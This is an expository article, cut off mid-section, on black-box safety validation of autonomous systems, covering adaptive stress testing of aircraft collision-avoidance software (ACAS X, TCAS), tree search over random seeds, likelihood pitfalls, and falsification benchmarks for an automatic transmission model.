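# Black-box safety validation of autonomous systems: finding failures with only a transition function

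## The problem: a system that can only be run step by step

Black-box safety validation tests an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, by running it in simulation and searching for conditions that make it fail. The tester disturbs the simulated world (with a gust of wind, a wrong sensor reading, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb), advances the simulation and records what happens, all without reading the system's code, solving its equations or inspecting the weights of its neural networks. Engineers use these runs to learn whether a system can fail, what its most likely failure looks like and how often it would fail in service. A Stanford AI Lab post points out that outside organisations can run the same tests for regulation or risk assessment.

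Simulation matters because testing an unfinished design on real roads or in real airspace can be too dangerous, and mathematical proof becomes impractical as systems grow. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from these two difficulties, and later work has largely adopted its definitions. In a cyber-physical system, software and physical machinery interact over time, as in cars, aircraft, robots and planetary rovers.

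### The parts of the problem

The system under test is the controller or driving policy whose safety is in question. The environment is everything it acts in, including the road, the weather and other traffic. A disturbance is anything uncertain in that environment that the tester may set. The term is deliberately broad. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) count both wind strength and other drivers' behaviour as disturbances.

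A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A failure is a run that violates the property. One failure is enough to refute the property, which is why it makes sense to search for failures. A finite run can't refute a claim that something good will eventually happen, because it might still happen after the run ends.

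The remaining part is the transition function, a procedure that takes the current state and a disturbance and returns the next state:

s′ = f(s, x)

Here s is the state of the whole simulation, x is the disturbance and s′ is the state one time step later. The controller's action does not appear in the formula because f contains the controller. For example, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial self-driving truck software by adding an error at each time step to the nearest vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. Each call of f added the error, ran the driving software, which planned from the wrong position, and then moved both vehicles in the simulator.

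One function covers both the system and its environment because a safety requirement can involve both. For example, examining the car alone can't settle whether it meets the requirement "The car shall not hit a pedestrian." Corso and colleagues also hold the system and the environment fixed during a test, so the tester can influence the outcome only through the disturbances.

### Why failures are sequences

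A small example shows most of what makes the problem hard. A position starts at 0. At each of four steps, it changes by a disturbance drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run fails if the final position is 8 or more. The transition function is f(s, x) = s + x, where s is the current position and x is the disturbance.

One ordinary disturbance will not cause a failure here. A push of 2 or more occurs about once in 44 draws, but four pushes of 2 in a row reach the threshold. Similarly, a vehicle may recover from one misjudged distance but not from a dozen that all err in the same direction. The search must therefore look for a trajectory, a whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible trajectories grows rapidly with the number of steps.

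Suppose the tester allows only the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at each step. Four steps give 5⁴ = 625 sequences, and exactly one of them fails. Eight steps give 390,625 sequences. Forty steps, a short drive if each step lasts half a second, give about 9 × 10²⁷. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need nearly 300 trillion years to check them all. In general, k choices at each of T steps make kᵀ sequences, which Lee and colleagues call "an exponential number of possible futures". Real disturbances also make k larger. Three pedestrians with five possible moves each already give 125 combinations per step, and wind speeds or sensor errors vary continuously.

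Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances at random and waits for a failure, works badly when failures are rare, as they usually are in mature safety-critical systems. In the toy example, about one random run in 31,600 fails, so 2,000 runs have a 6% chance of containing at least one failure.

Warner and colleagues ran into this problem with the truck. Their 2,000 Monte Carlo runs of a manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in ahead took 26 hours and produced no collision. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure probabilities above roughly 1 in 670. Two directed searches did find collisions. Adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures, caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model to produce dangerous noise sequences, caused one in about 3% of 300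 runs. Including 1,000 training runs, each method used 1,300 runs in total, fewer than the 2,000 Monte Carlo runs.

### Three questions about failure

Let X = (x₁, …, x_T) be a disturbance trajectory and F(X) the sequence of states produced by applying f to it step by step. Let ψ be the set of state sequences that satisfy the safety property. A disturbance model p(X) gives the likelihood of each disturbance trajectory in real operation. Corso and colleagues use these to define three tasks.

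- Falsification: find any X such that F(X) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the X that maximises p(X), subject to F(X) ∉ ψ.
- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = E[ 1{F(X) ∉ ψ} ], with X drawn from p. The term in braces counts 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, so its average is the fraction of runs that fail.

Falsification is easy in the toy example. The sequences (8, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3) both fail, but neither is much use to an engineer, since a single push of eight standard deviations will in practice never occur. Lee and colleagues point out a similar problem in driving. Another car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so a tester can nearly always find a collision that nobody could have avoided. It is more useful to know which collisions are likely.

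To find the most-likely failure of the toy, take the likelihood of a sequence of four independent normal disturbances. It is proportional to

exp( −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²) / 2 )

Maximising the likelihood means making the sum of squares as small as possible while the disturbances still add up to at least 8. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the disturbances are equal, so the most likely sequence is (2, 2, 2, 2), with a sum of squares of 16. The sequence (8, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of squares of 64, which makes it about 26 billion times less likely.

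The final position is the sum of four independent standard normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0, variance 4 and standard deviation 2. A failure is a final position of 8 or more, which is at least four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of failure is therefore about 3.2 in 100,000.

These answers can't be inferred from one another. If we change the rule so that a run also fails when it ends at −8 or below, the failure probability doubles, but the likelihood of the most-likely failure stays the same. The most-likely failure is also not typical of failures in general. In failing runs of the original toy example, individual disturbances average about 2.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so hardly any of these runs resemble the most-likely failure, with its four equal disturbances.

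A method that does well at one task can also be mediocre at another. In the truck tests, AST produced thirty times as many collisions per run as DiFS, but the DiFS collisions were on average far more likely under the noise model. AST was clearly the better tool for finding any failure quickly. Someone who wants to know what will go wrong on the road could reasonably prefer fewer but likelier failures, which DiFS was better at finding.

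Falsification does not need p(X), but the other two tasks cannot be stated without it, and their answers are only as accurate as that model. If the toy's disturbances had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the most-likely failure would still be four pushes of 2, but the failure probability would rise more than thirteenfold, to about 43 in 100,000. Testers usually build p(X) from recorded data or expert judgement. Warner and colleagues instead took the largest position error that a sensor specification might permit, growing with distance, and used it as the noise model. The tester then does not have to measure a particular sensor, but the likelihoods describe a sensor at the limit of its specification, and a better sensor should lead to fewer failures.

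When the survey appeared, only two of the nine available tools went beyond falsification to the harder tasks, Corso told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. One searched for the most likely failure, and the other estimated the probability of failure.

### What makes a box black

We could answer the toy example's three questions by hand because we could see its rule. Knowing that f(s, x) = s + x, we can work out the distribution of the final position without running the system. If the rule is replaced by a compiled program that accepts x and returns s′, answering the same questions means deciding how to use a limited number of runs.

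Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A white-box system can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language. A grey-box system lies in between, such as a car whose equations of motion the tester knows but whose steering network they don't. The definition depends on what the tester can do with their knowledge of the system. An engineer may have every weight of a billion-parameter neural network and still have to treat it as a black box, because the weights don't help predict what the network will do. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that a manufacturer may seal a component to protect proprietary information.

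White-box methods can prove that no failure exists, which black-box methods generally cannot. However, a proof has to cover every behaviour the model allows, which limits the size of the systems white-box methods can handle. Black-box methods can test much larger systems, but finite sampling of a continuous space of disturbances always leaves gaps. A search that finds no failure therefore can't establish that none exists, though confidence grows with the number of runs and the quality of the search.

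The words "verification" and "validation" don't match this difference, and authors use them inconsistently. Corso and colleagues adopt the systems-engineering sense, in which verification means proving that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means ensuring that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. They chose "validation" to stress the testing of full prototypes in simulated operating conditions, and left formal verification out of their survey. Current usage is broader. The 2026 textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, shares authors with the survey but uses "validation" to cover formal methods as well as falsification and probability estimation, as does Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. Sitorus and colleagues note that verification researchers often count falsification as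 part of their own field. The label matters less than which cases a method covers, since a formal proof concerns all the cases in a model and a test concerns only the finite set that somebody ran.

### What the tester can see and control

The term "black box" doesn't specify how much information the tester gets from a run, but that amount determines which search methods are possible. Three arrangements are common.

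Under the most restrictive interface for a step-by-step search, the tester submits a complete disturbance trajectory and receives one score for the whole run. The score measures how close the run came to failure. In the toy example, it is 8 minus the final position; for two vehicles, it might be the smallest distance between them. One reason for this arrangement is to protect trade secrets. Matthew O'Kelly, who helped develop such a method, said in VentureBeat's *AI researchers devise failure detection method for safety critical machine learning* that developers return the scores but "don't tell you what actually happened during the rollout."

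A tester with only a score cannot react to events halfway through a run or keep the promising first half of one and vary the rest. The tester has to search over all T steps at once, and the search space grows exponentially with T. But almost any simulator can supply a score, and general-purpose optimisation software can use it. The toy example is easy for such software because raising any disturbance by 1 lowers the score by exactly 1. Scores from real systems tend to have many local minima, where every small change makes the run safer although a failure exists elsewhere. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, the tester has no information to guide the search until the first failure is found.

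When the step function exposes the state, the tester can inspect s′ after each call of f before choosing the next disturbance. The tester can then search for a rule that maps states to disturbances ("if the pedestrian is still on the kerb, step out now") rather than for a fixed list of numbers. Reinforcement learning produces such rules, and many of its algorithms require only a simulator that can return to its starting state and step forward.

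Some simulators can also restore an earlier state. Suppose a run of the toy example has reached position 4 after two steps. About one in 430 random continuations from there ends in failure, compared with one in 31,600 from the start, so a tester who can save that state and return to it will find failures far sooner. Without a restore function, the tester has to go back to 0 and repeat the same two disturbances, which takes extra steps and works only if the simulator adds no randomness of its own. Most path-planning methods grow a tree of visited states until a branch reaches a failure. They need either exact replay or restoration, so they are largely unusable with a simulator that offers neither.

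*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of access to a system, from weakest to strongest. With online access, every run begins from the initial conditions. A local simulator can also return to any state already encountered, and a generative model can start from any state. Returning to old states is usually easy, and *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) suggests doing it by saving checkpoints of the simulator. Starting from arbitrary states is riskier for safety work, because the tester may pick one that no real run would reach. For example, a toy run placed at 7.9 with one step left fails 46% of the time, but this doesn't show how a run would get to 7.9.

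Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a given class can take an intractable number of samples even when the learner can return to any state it has visited. The learner must also choose which states to return to, and *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this choice as perhaps the greatest challenge in using simulators that allow such returns.

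In the third arrangement, the simulator still advances one step at a time, but its state is hidden and the tester cannot set the disturbances directly. The tester controls only a random seed, a number from which a computer generates a reproducible series of random-looking values. In the toy, the tester would supply a seed at each step and the simulator would turn it into a draw from the normal distribution, without revealing the position. The tester could not choose a push of 2, and could not make small adjustments either, since seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated draws. Methods that compare states, including the tree-growing planners, cannot be used because the states are hidden.

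The same seeds in the same order still reproduce the same run, so a tester can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there, without learning what the state was. Lee and colleagues built a search on this repeatability and used it on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

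## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching with random seeds alone

Large airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks close. Since the 1990s most of these computers have run the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a long list of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. The rules are hard to revise because changing one can shift both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore funded a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which uses a large table of numbers instead of rules. An optimisation program scores each possible instruction for each situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the instruction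 with the best score.

For both systems, a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate the chance of such an event ending in an actual collision at below one in ten. No system can prevent every near collision, because sensors err and pilots need time to react. Alerting much earlier would prevent more of them, but would also cause so many unnecessary alerts that pilots might stop trusting the system. So the developers of ACAS X needed to know which near collisions would remain.

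Lee and colleagues searched for them as members of the ACAS X validation team. The FAA gave them prototypes as a binary library, a compiled file that a computer can run but people can't easily read. The library had functions to start it and step it forward in time, but none to read the memory it kept between steps. Only part of the difficulty comes from secrecy. The published standard for ACAS X now includes its logic as source code, and even researchers who could analyse the logic directly had to simplify it first.

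### A simulated encounter

The binary needs aircraft to protect, so Lee and colleagues built a simulator around it. In a two-aircraft encounter, each aircraft carries its own copy of ACAS X. Once per simulated second, a sensor model gives each copy the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. The copy may then issue a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. A pilot model turns the advisory into control commands, and a model of the aircraft's motion computes the next position. The two copies also exchange coordination messages so that they don't instruct both aircraft to climb or both to descend.

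The only random part is how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. The simulator models this with a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar recordings of US air traffic. The model gives a probability distribution for the pilots' commands, which are changes in speed, climb rate and turn rate. These commands are the disturbances. The laboratory's model also supplies realistic starting positions from which a near collision is likely, and each search keeps its starting position fixed.

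Simulated pilots respond to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to any later one after three, and they always comply in full. During the first delay they carry on with whatever they were doing. The sensors have no noise.

### Replaying seeds to return to a state

The search controls the simulator through three functions.

- Initialize puts the simulation back in its fixed starting state.
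- Step takes a seed, uses it to set the random number generator, draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and advances the simulation. It returns the likelihood of that disturbance (ρ), a flag showing whether a failure has occurred (e) and the miss distance (d).
- IsTerminal reports whether the run is over, either because a failure has occurred or because the run has reached its maximum length, here 50 steps.

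Lee and colleagues used the distance between the aircraft at their closest point as the miss distance, a score for how close the run came to failure. They call a simulator with this interface a seed-action simulator, because the search's only action is to pick a seed.

The search has no access to positions or speeds, so it identifies each state by the list of seeds that led to it. Initialize always produces the same starting state and each seed fixes every random draw in its step, so replaying the list reproduces the state.

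*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) gives a short routine that returns the simulator to an earlier state by calling Initialize and then calling Step with each seed in the list that led there. Returning to the thirtieth second of an encounter therefore takes 30 steps of simulation. The search also can't detect when two different lists have led to nearly the same situation, so it has to learn about each list separately.

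In return, the interface requires very little work from the simulator's builders. A large simulator may contain dozens of modules, each with its own memory, and saving the full state means collecting the memory of every module. Setting one global seed is usually much easier.

Choosing seeds uniformly at random is ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, since it samples disturbances with their probabilities under the disturbance model. A search can do better only by recording which seeds gave good results and building on them.

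### The reward for a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats that search as a reinforcement learning problem. A learner picks an action at each step, receives a number called the reward, and tries to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. In AST the learner controls the environment, and it earns most by making the system under test fail in a likely way. Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows:

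- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run has ended in a failure
- −d, if the run has ended without one
- log ρ, at every step before the end.

For a run that fails, these add up to

R_E + log ρ₀ + log ρ₁ + … = R_E + log(ρ₀ × ρ₁ × …)

The product in brackets is the likelihood of the whole disturbance trajectory. Every failing run earns the same R_E, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most likely one. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, and the argument only needs it to be increasing.)

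The comparison between failing and safe runs is less straightforward because it depends on the size of R_E. In the toy example, for instance, a run fails when four random pushes add up to 8 or more, and the miss distance is 8 minus the final position.

| Disturbances | Final position | Sum of log ρ | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, safe | −3.7 | −11.7 | −11.7 |
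| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4, safe | −5.7 | −9.7 | −9.7 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8, fails | −11.7 | −11.7 | −1.7 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12, fails | −21.7 | −21.7 | −11.7 |

With R_E at zero, the best run is four pushes of 1, which is safe. The learner gets a higher total by going halfway to a failure than by making the unlikely pushes needed to complete it. Once R_E exceeds 2, the most-likely failure has the highest total, but a real search may not find that run. If R_E is 10 and the search has tried only the second and fourth rows of the table, it will return the safe run and discard the failure it found. Setting R_E well above the minimum is therefore safer.

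In the aircraft tests, the penalty for miss distance would usually be enough to make a failing run score higher than a safe one, even with R_E at zero, as in the 2015 version. Two aircraft that avoid a near collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a safe run loses at least 100 points if d is in feet. By comparison, the likelihood terms in one typical collision that Lee and colleagues reported add up to about −40.

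That first version initially did not include miss distance in its score. Every safe run scored minus infinity, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the search was largely Monte Carlo sampling until it happened to find a failure. Including miss distance lets the search favor a run with a closest approach of 700 feet over one with a closest approach of 3,000 feet.

Miss distance is an imperfect measure because it is a straight-line distance, while a near collision is defined by a wide, flat cylinder around each aircraft. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are only 10 feet from a failure. If one is instead 150 feet directly above the other, they are 50 feet from a failure, but the run scores better because the miss distance is smaller.

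### Monte Carlo tree search over seeds

To maximise the reward, Lee and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search and called their version Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators. It builds a tree in which each node is a list of seeds and each branch adds a seed. Each iteration has four stages and simulates one encounter from start to finish.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows seeds it has tried before. At each node it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average total reward that later followed that seed, N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there.
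2. **Widening.** At some visits, the search draws a new random seed instead of reusing an old one. It does this only if the node has fewer than kN^α seeds so far.
3. **Rollout.** When the run reaches a list that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it as a new node. It then finishes the run with random seeds.
4. **Update.** The search adds up the rewards and adjusts the average Q for each seed it followed inside the tree.

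The square root in the selection rule is an exploration bonus, which favours seeds with few trials. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed with 50 trials gets a bonus of about 30 and a seed with two trials gets about 152. The search therefore picks the seed with two trials unless its average reward is more than about 120 points lower, which is roughly the effect of 120 feet of extra miss distance. As trials accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends more on the average rewards.

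Widening limits how many of the enormous number of possible seeds the search tries at each node. If the search drew a new seed at every visit, each average would rest on a single run. With the values Lee and colleagues chose (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. At 2,000 visits, that is an average of about six visits per seed, with most going to the seeds that look best.

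Rollouts use random seeds, so the pilots in that part of the run behave according to the disturbance model. The search doesn't store rollout seeds in the tree, but the best run may well contain many of them, so it separately records the highest total reward so far and the complete list of seeds that produced it. Because Q is an average, a seed that leads to one excellent run and many poor ones will have a mediocre Q, but the record still preserves the excellent run. At the end, the search returns the recorded list, which an engineer can replay to see the same failure.

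After a fixed number of iterations, the 2015 version committed to the best first seed, then started a new search for the second, and so on to the end of the encounter. The 2020 version instead runs every iteration from the starting state and doesn't commit to any seed until it returns its best run.

In theory, tree search with widening converges on the best possible run as the number of iterations grows without limit. Lee and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so their "most likely" failures are the most likely ones the search found, and more likely ones may exist.

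### The near collisions it found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, each from a different starting position, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They then searched 100 three-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them. Both figures already appear in the 2015 paper, so they probably come from the step-by-step version of the search.

They also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo on a laptop, giving each method the same time for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Comparing by time is fairer than comparing by number of runs because tree search does extra bookkeeping. Tree search found more near collisions as the time limit increased to about 2,500 seconds per encounter, while Monte Carlo found none at any limit.

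This is good evidence that the search works, but 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X, because the search started from positions chosen to be dangerous and then looked for the worst things the pilots might plausibly do. For an actual failure rate, Lee and colleagues cite simulations by Lincoln Laboratory. In one set of about six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

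The other 82 encounters are not evidence of safety either. There may be no sequence of pilot commands that leads to a near collision from those starting positions, or 2,000 iterations may have been too few to find one, and the search cannot determine which.

Lee and colleagues found that a near collision rarely had a single cause. Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the first aircraft to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot reacted, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the second. ACAS X then reversed the instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time to avoid a near collision, which came 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which brought them together sooner.

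Other failures involved a sharp turn, a sudden climb or dive towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who manoeuvred sharply against the advisory before obeying it. Pilots rarely do these things. A designer could make ACAS X respond earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights.

The searches with three aircraft produced the most interesting fault. Aircraft exchange coordination messages in pairs to settle which will go up and which will go down. With three aircraft, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally it stays level and the others pass above and below it. In several runs, however, all three received contradictory messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

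When Lee and colleagues reported this, the ACAS X developers said they already knew about the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it. The search still found a real design fault without access to the coordination logic inside the binary, which is a more convincing test of the method than finding a collision caused by reckless flying.

The 25% figure also needs some care, because the starting positions for the three-aircraft encounters did not come from a radar-based model. The simulator placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, all flying towards its centre and due to meet there after about 40 seconds. This setup is a demanding test, but it doesn't represent how often three aircraft meet in this way.

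The simulator's idealised pilots and sensors exaggerate some risks and hide others. Real crews receive a traffic alert before any advisory, which makes them less likely to blunder towards another aircraft. The simulator leaves this effect out, so it exaggerates the chance of sudden manoeuvres. But because its sensors are perfect and its pilots always obey advisories, a search cannot find failures that start with a bad measurement or a disobeyed advisory. It could not have found the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, described by Katz and colleagues, in which the crew of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

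### Likelihoods that are not probabilities

Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each failure they describe. For the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, it is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This number is a probability density, so it can't be read as odds of one in 200 million billion.

When a disturbance can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of drawing any particular value is zero. The density gives the probability per unit of that range, so it depends on the unit. Suppose the toy example measures position in metres. The most likely failure, four pushes of 2 metres, has a density of 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. If we measure in centimetres, the density of each push falls by a factor of 100, so the density of the run falls to 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The probability of failing is about 3.2 in 100,000 in either unit.

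Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, make this criticism from inside NASA, where much of the later work on AST took place. They warn that readers can mistake such values for evidence of exceptionally low risk. They also say that the values are not meaningful even in relative terms, because the density at one point does not show how many similar runs also fail. A tall, narrow peak in the density can contain less probability than a low, broad one.

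That second point seems slightly too strong. If two runs have the same length and the same units, the ratio of their densities shows which has the more probable immediate surroundings. The densities can therefore be used to sort individual runs, as the 2015 paper proposes. But engineers usually want to know which kind of failure will happen more often, and the densities aren't enough to decide that.

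Even sorting by density fails when the runs have different lengths, as they do here because an encounter stops at the moment of failure. Suppose a toy run also stops as soon as the position reaches 8. Three pushes of 2.67 metres would then be enough. The run of four pushes has nearly six times the density of the run of three if distance is measured in metres, but only about one seventeenth if it is measured in centimetres. The order reverses because the longer run's density has one more factor that depends on the unit.

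The aircraft results have the same problem. Besides the failure at 36 seconds, Lee and colleagues describe one at 48 seconds with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The two densities have different units and can't be compared, although the later failure appears to be 12 times as likely. This also affects the search, because the reward adds up the logarithms of these densities. Depending on the units, an extra second of flight may raise or lower the learner's reward. One remedy is to continue every run to the same length, which Lipkis and Agogino do with random disturbances when they estimate probabilities.

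The densities also don't account for how likely the starting position is. They cover only how the pilots fly once the encounter has begun, so a likely sequence of commands may start from a position that aircraft rarely reach.

### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

Before replacing a collision avoidance system, a regulator will want to know whether the new one fails anywhere the old one succeeds. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted the search to look for such cases. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side on the same seeds, one with a newer ACAS X prototype and the other with TCAS, which the FAA had also supplied as a binary.

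From the outside, the pair still looks like one seed-action simulator, so the same tree search works without changes. Only the reward is different. Writing 1 for the simulation with ACAS X and 2 for the one with TCAS, it adds up to:

- R_E if run 1 fails, or −d₁ if it ends safely
- −R_E if run 2 fails, or +d₂ if it ends safely
- log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ for each step before the end.

The reward is highest when the ACAS X aircraft nearly collide and the TCAS aircraft stay well apart. The d₂ term has the drawback of rewarding extra separation well beyond what the TCAS aircraft need to be safe. Ignoring likelihoods, a run in which TCAS keeps its aircraft 3,000 feet apart and ACAS X keeps its own 600 feet apart scores 2,400. A run in which ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps its aircraft 1,500 feet apart scores R_E + 1,500, so R_E must exceed 900 for the failure to score higher.

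Sharing seeds gives both simulations the same disturbances as long as the aircraft behave identically. Once the two systems issue different advice, the aircraft move to different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot commands. This is realistic, but part of a difference in outcome may then come from the pilots rather than the advice.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each. Each search took three hours on one processor, for a total of about 11 months of processor time. They added a penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those cases and wanted to see others. Of the 27,000 runs they kept, 28 contained a near collision.

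In one of them, the two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its original advisories, which now directed the aircraft back toward each other. TCAS gave no advisory in its version of the encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link cases like this to the deliberate design of ACAS X to alert later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

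They later ran the opposite search, for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not. This time 39 of the 27,000 runs contained a near collision. In one, both aircraft flew almost straight at each other at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer. It then reversed the instructions, but the pilots took time to respond, so the aircraft crossed twice more, and the third crossing ended in a near collision. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier, did not reverse them, and avoided the near collision.

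Lee and colleagues are reassured that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X. But the ten best runs from one encounter are often close variants of each other, so counting encounters is more informative than counting runs. The 28 ACAS X failures came from 10 encounters and the 39 TCAS failures from 22. If encounters with failures were equally common for both systems, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20.

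These numbers count what a search could find with fixed effort, but an encounter that is easy to find may be very rare in real traffic. The Lincoln Laboratory simulations are much better evidence on which system is safer. Across three sets of encounters, the largest with 75 million, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. Differential testing adds examples of the remaining cases where ACAS X does worse than the system it replaces, which an average can't provide.

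RTCA, the US body that sets aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certification, but these results were one part of a large programme. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of the airliner version also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and evaluated the system for nine months on flights across the United States.

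### Later work at NASA

Researchers soon applied AST beyond collision avoidance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to test the part of a commercial flight management system, then still in development, that predicts the aircraft's path.

NASA researchers then returned to ACAS X to test the version for small drones, ACAS sXu. Because the aircraft are small, a failure means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and reported significantly better performance. The paper also explains why an automatic search suits independent testers. Testers often speed up Monte Carlo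 simulation by steering it towards situations they expect to be dangerous, so they may miss failures they didn't expect.

In slides on a similar test, Lipkis and Agogino report that their trained network caused a failure in 97% of runs. This figure isn't comparable to the 18% from the airliner tests, because the aircraft, the pilots' reaction times and the definition of failure all differ. A trained network can apply what it learned to starting positions it has not seen, whereas a tree applies to only one, so each new encounter needs a new search.

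A search can have a high success rate without finding a variety of failures. Lipkis and Agogino point out that AST, if run long enough, returns minor variations of a single most likely failure. A network trained on many starting positions can learn several kinds of failure, but from any one position it still searches only for the most likely failure.

They also used AST to estimate the actual probability of failure. Their method samples many runs close to the failures that AST has found, then corrects for having sampled them too often. They tested it on a simple model of an aircraft landing in gusty wind, whose exact failure probability they could calculate: 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million sampled runs, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than a trillion runs on average to produce one failure. But the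 model had two known ways to fail, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that incomplete training makes the estimate too low, which would make a system look safer than it is.

The two researchers wrote a software package, *AdaStress*, which NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* lists as open source. Its black-box interface to a simulator accepts only a random seed, as in the original ACAS X tests. Its grey-box interface also lets the search see and set the disturbances. In the NASA slides *AI Verification Tools*, Agogino presents the small-drone system as a case study and says the package can find previously unknown failure conditions.

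More recently, researchers have applied AST to language models, with pieces of text as the disturbances. Katz and colleagues include this among the later uses of AST, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists ASTRA, a toolbox for it that dates from April 2025.

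## An automatic transmission: searching with one score per run

The search for ACAS X failures could set a new seed after every simulated second. Many falsification methods work with less access, using only a single score for each complete run.

Researchers compare such methods every year in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, the competition for Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car that changes gear. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results.

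One of the competition's models is a car with an automatic transmission, built in the simulation software Simulink. The car starts at rest. The tester sets the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) throughout the run, and may press both pedals at once. The simulator computes the road speed, the engine speed and the gear. The pedal movements are the disturbances. They have no disturbance model, so all movements within the limits count equally, and the competition covers only falsification.

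### Requirements as formulas

The simplest requirement is that the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The competition states it in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for claims about quantities that change over time:

always[0,20] (speed < 120)

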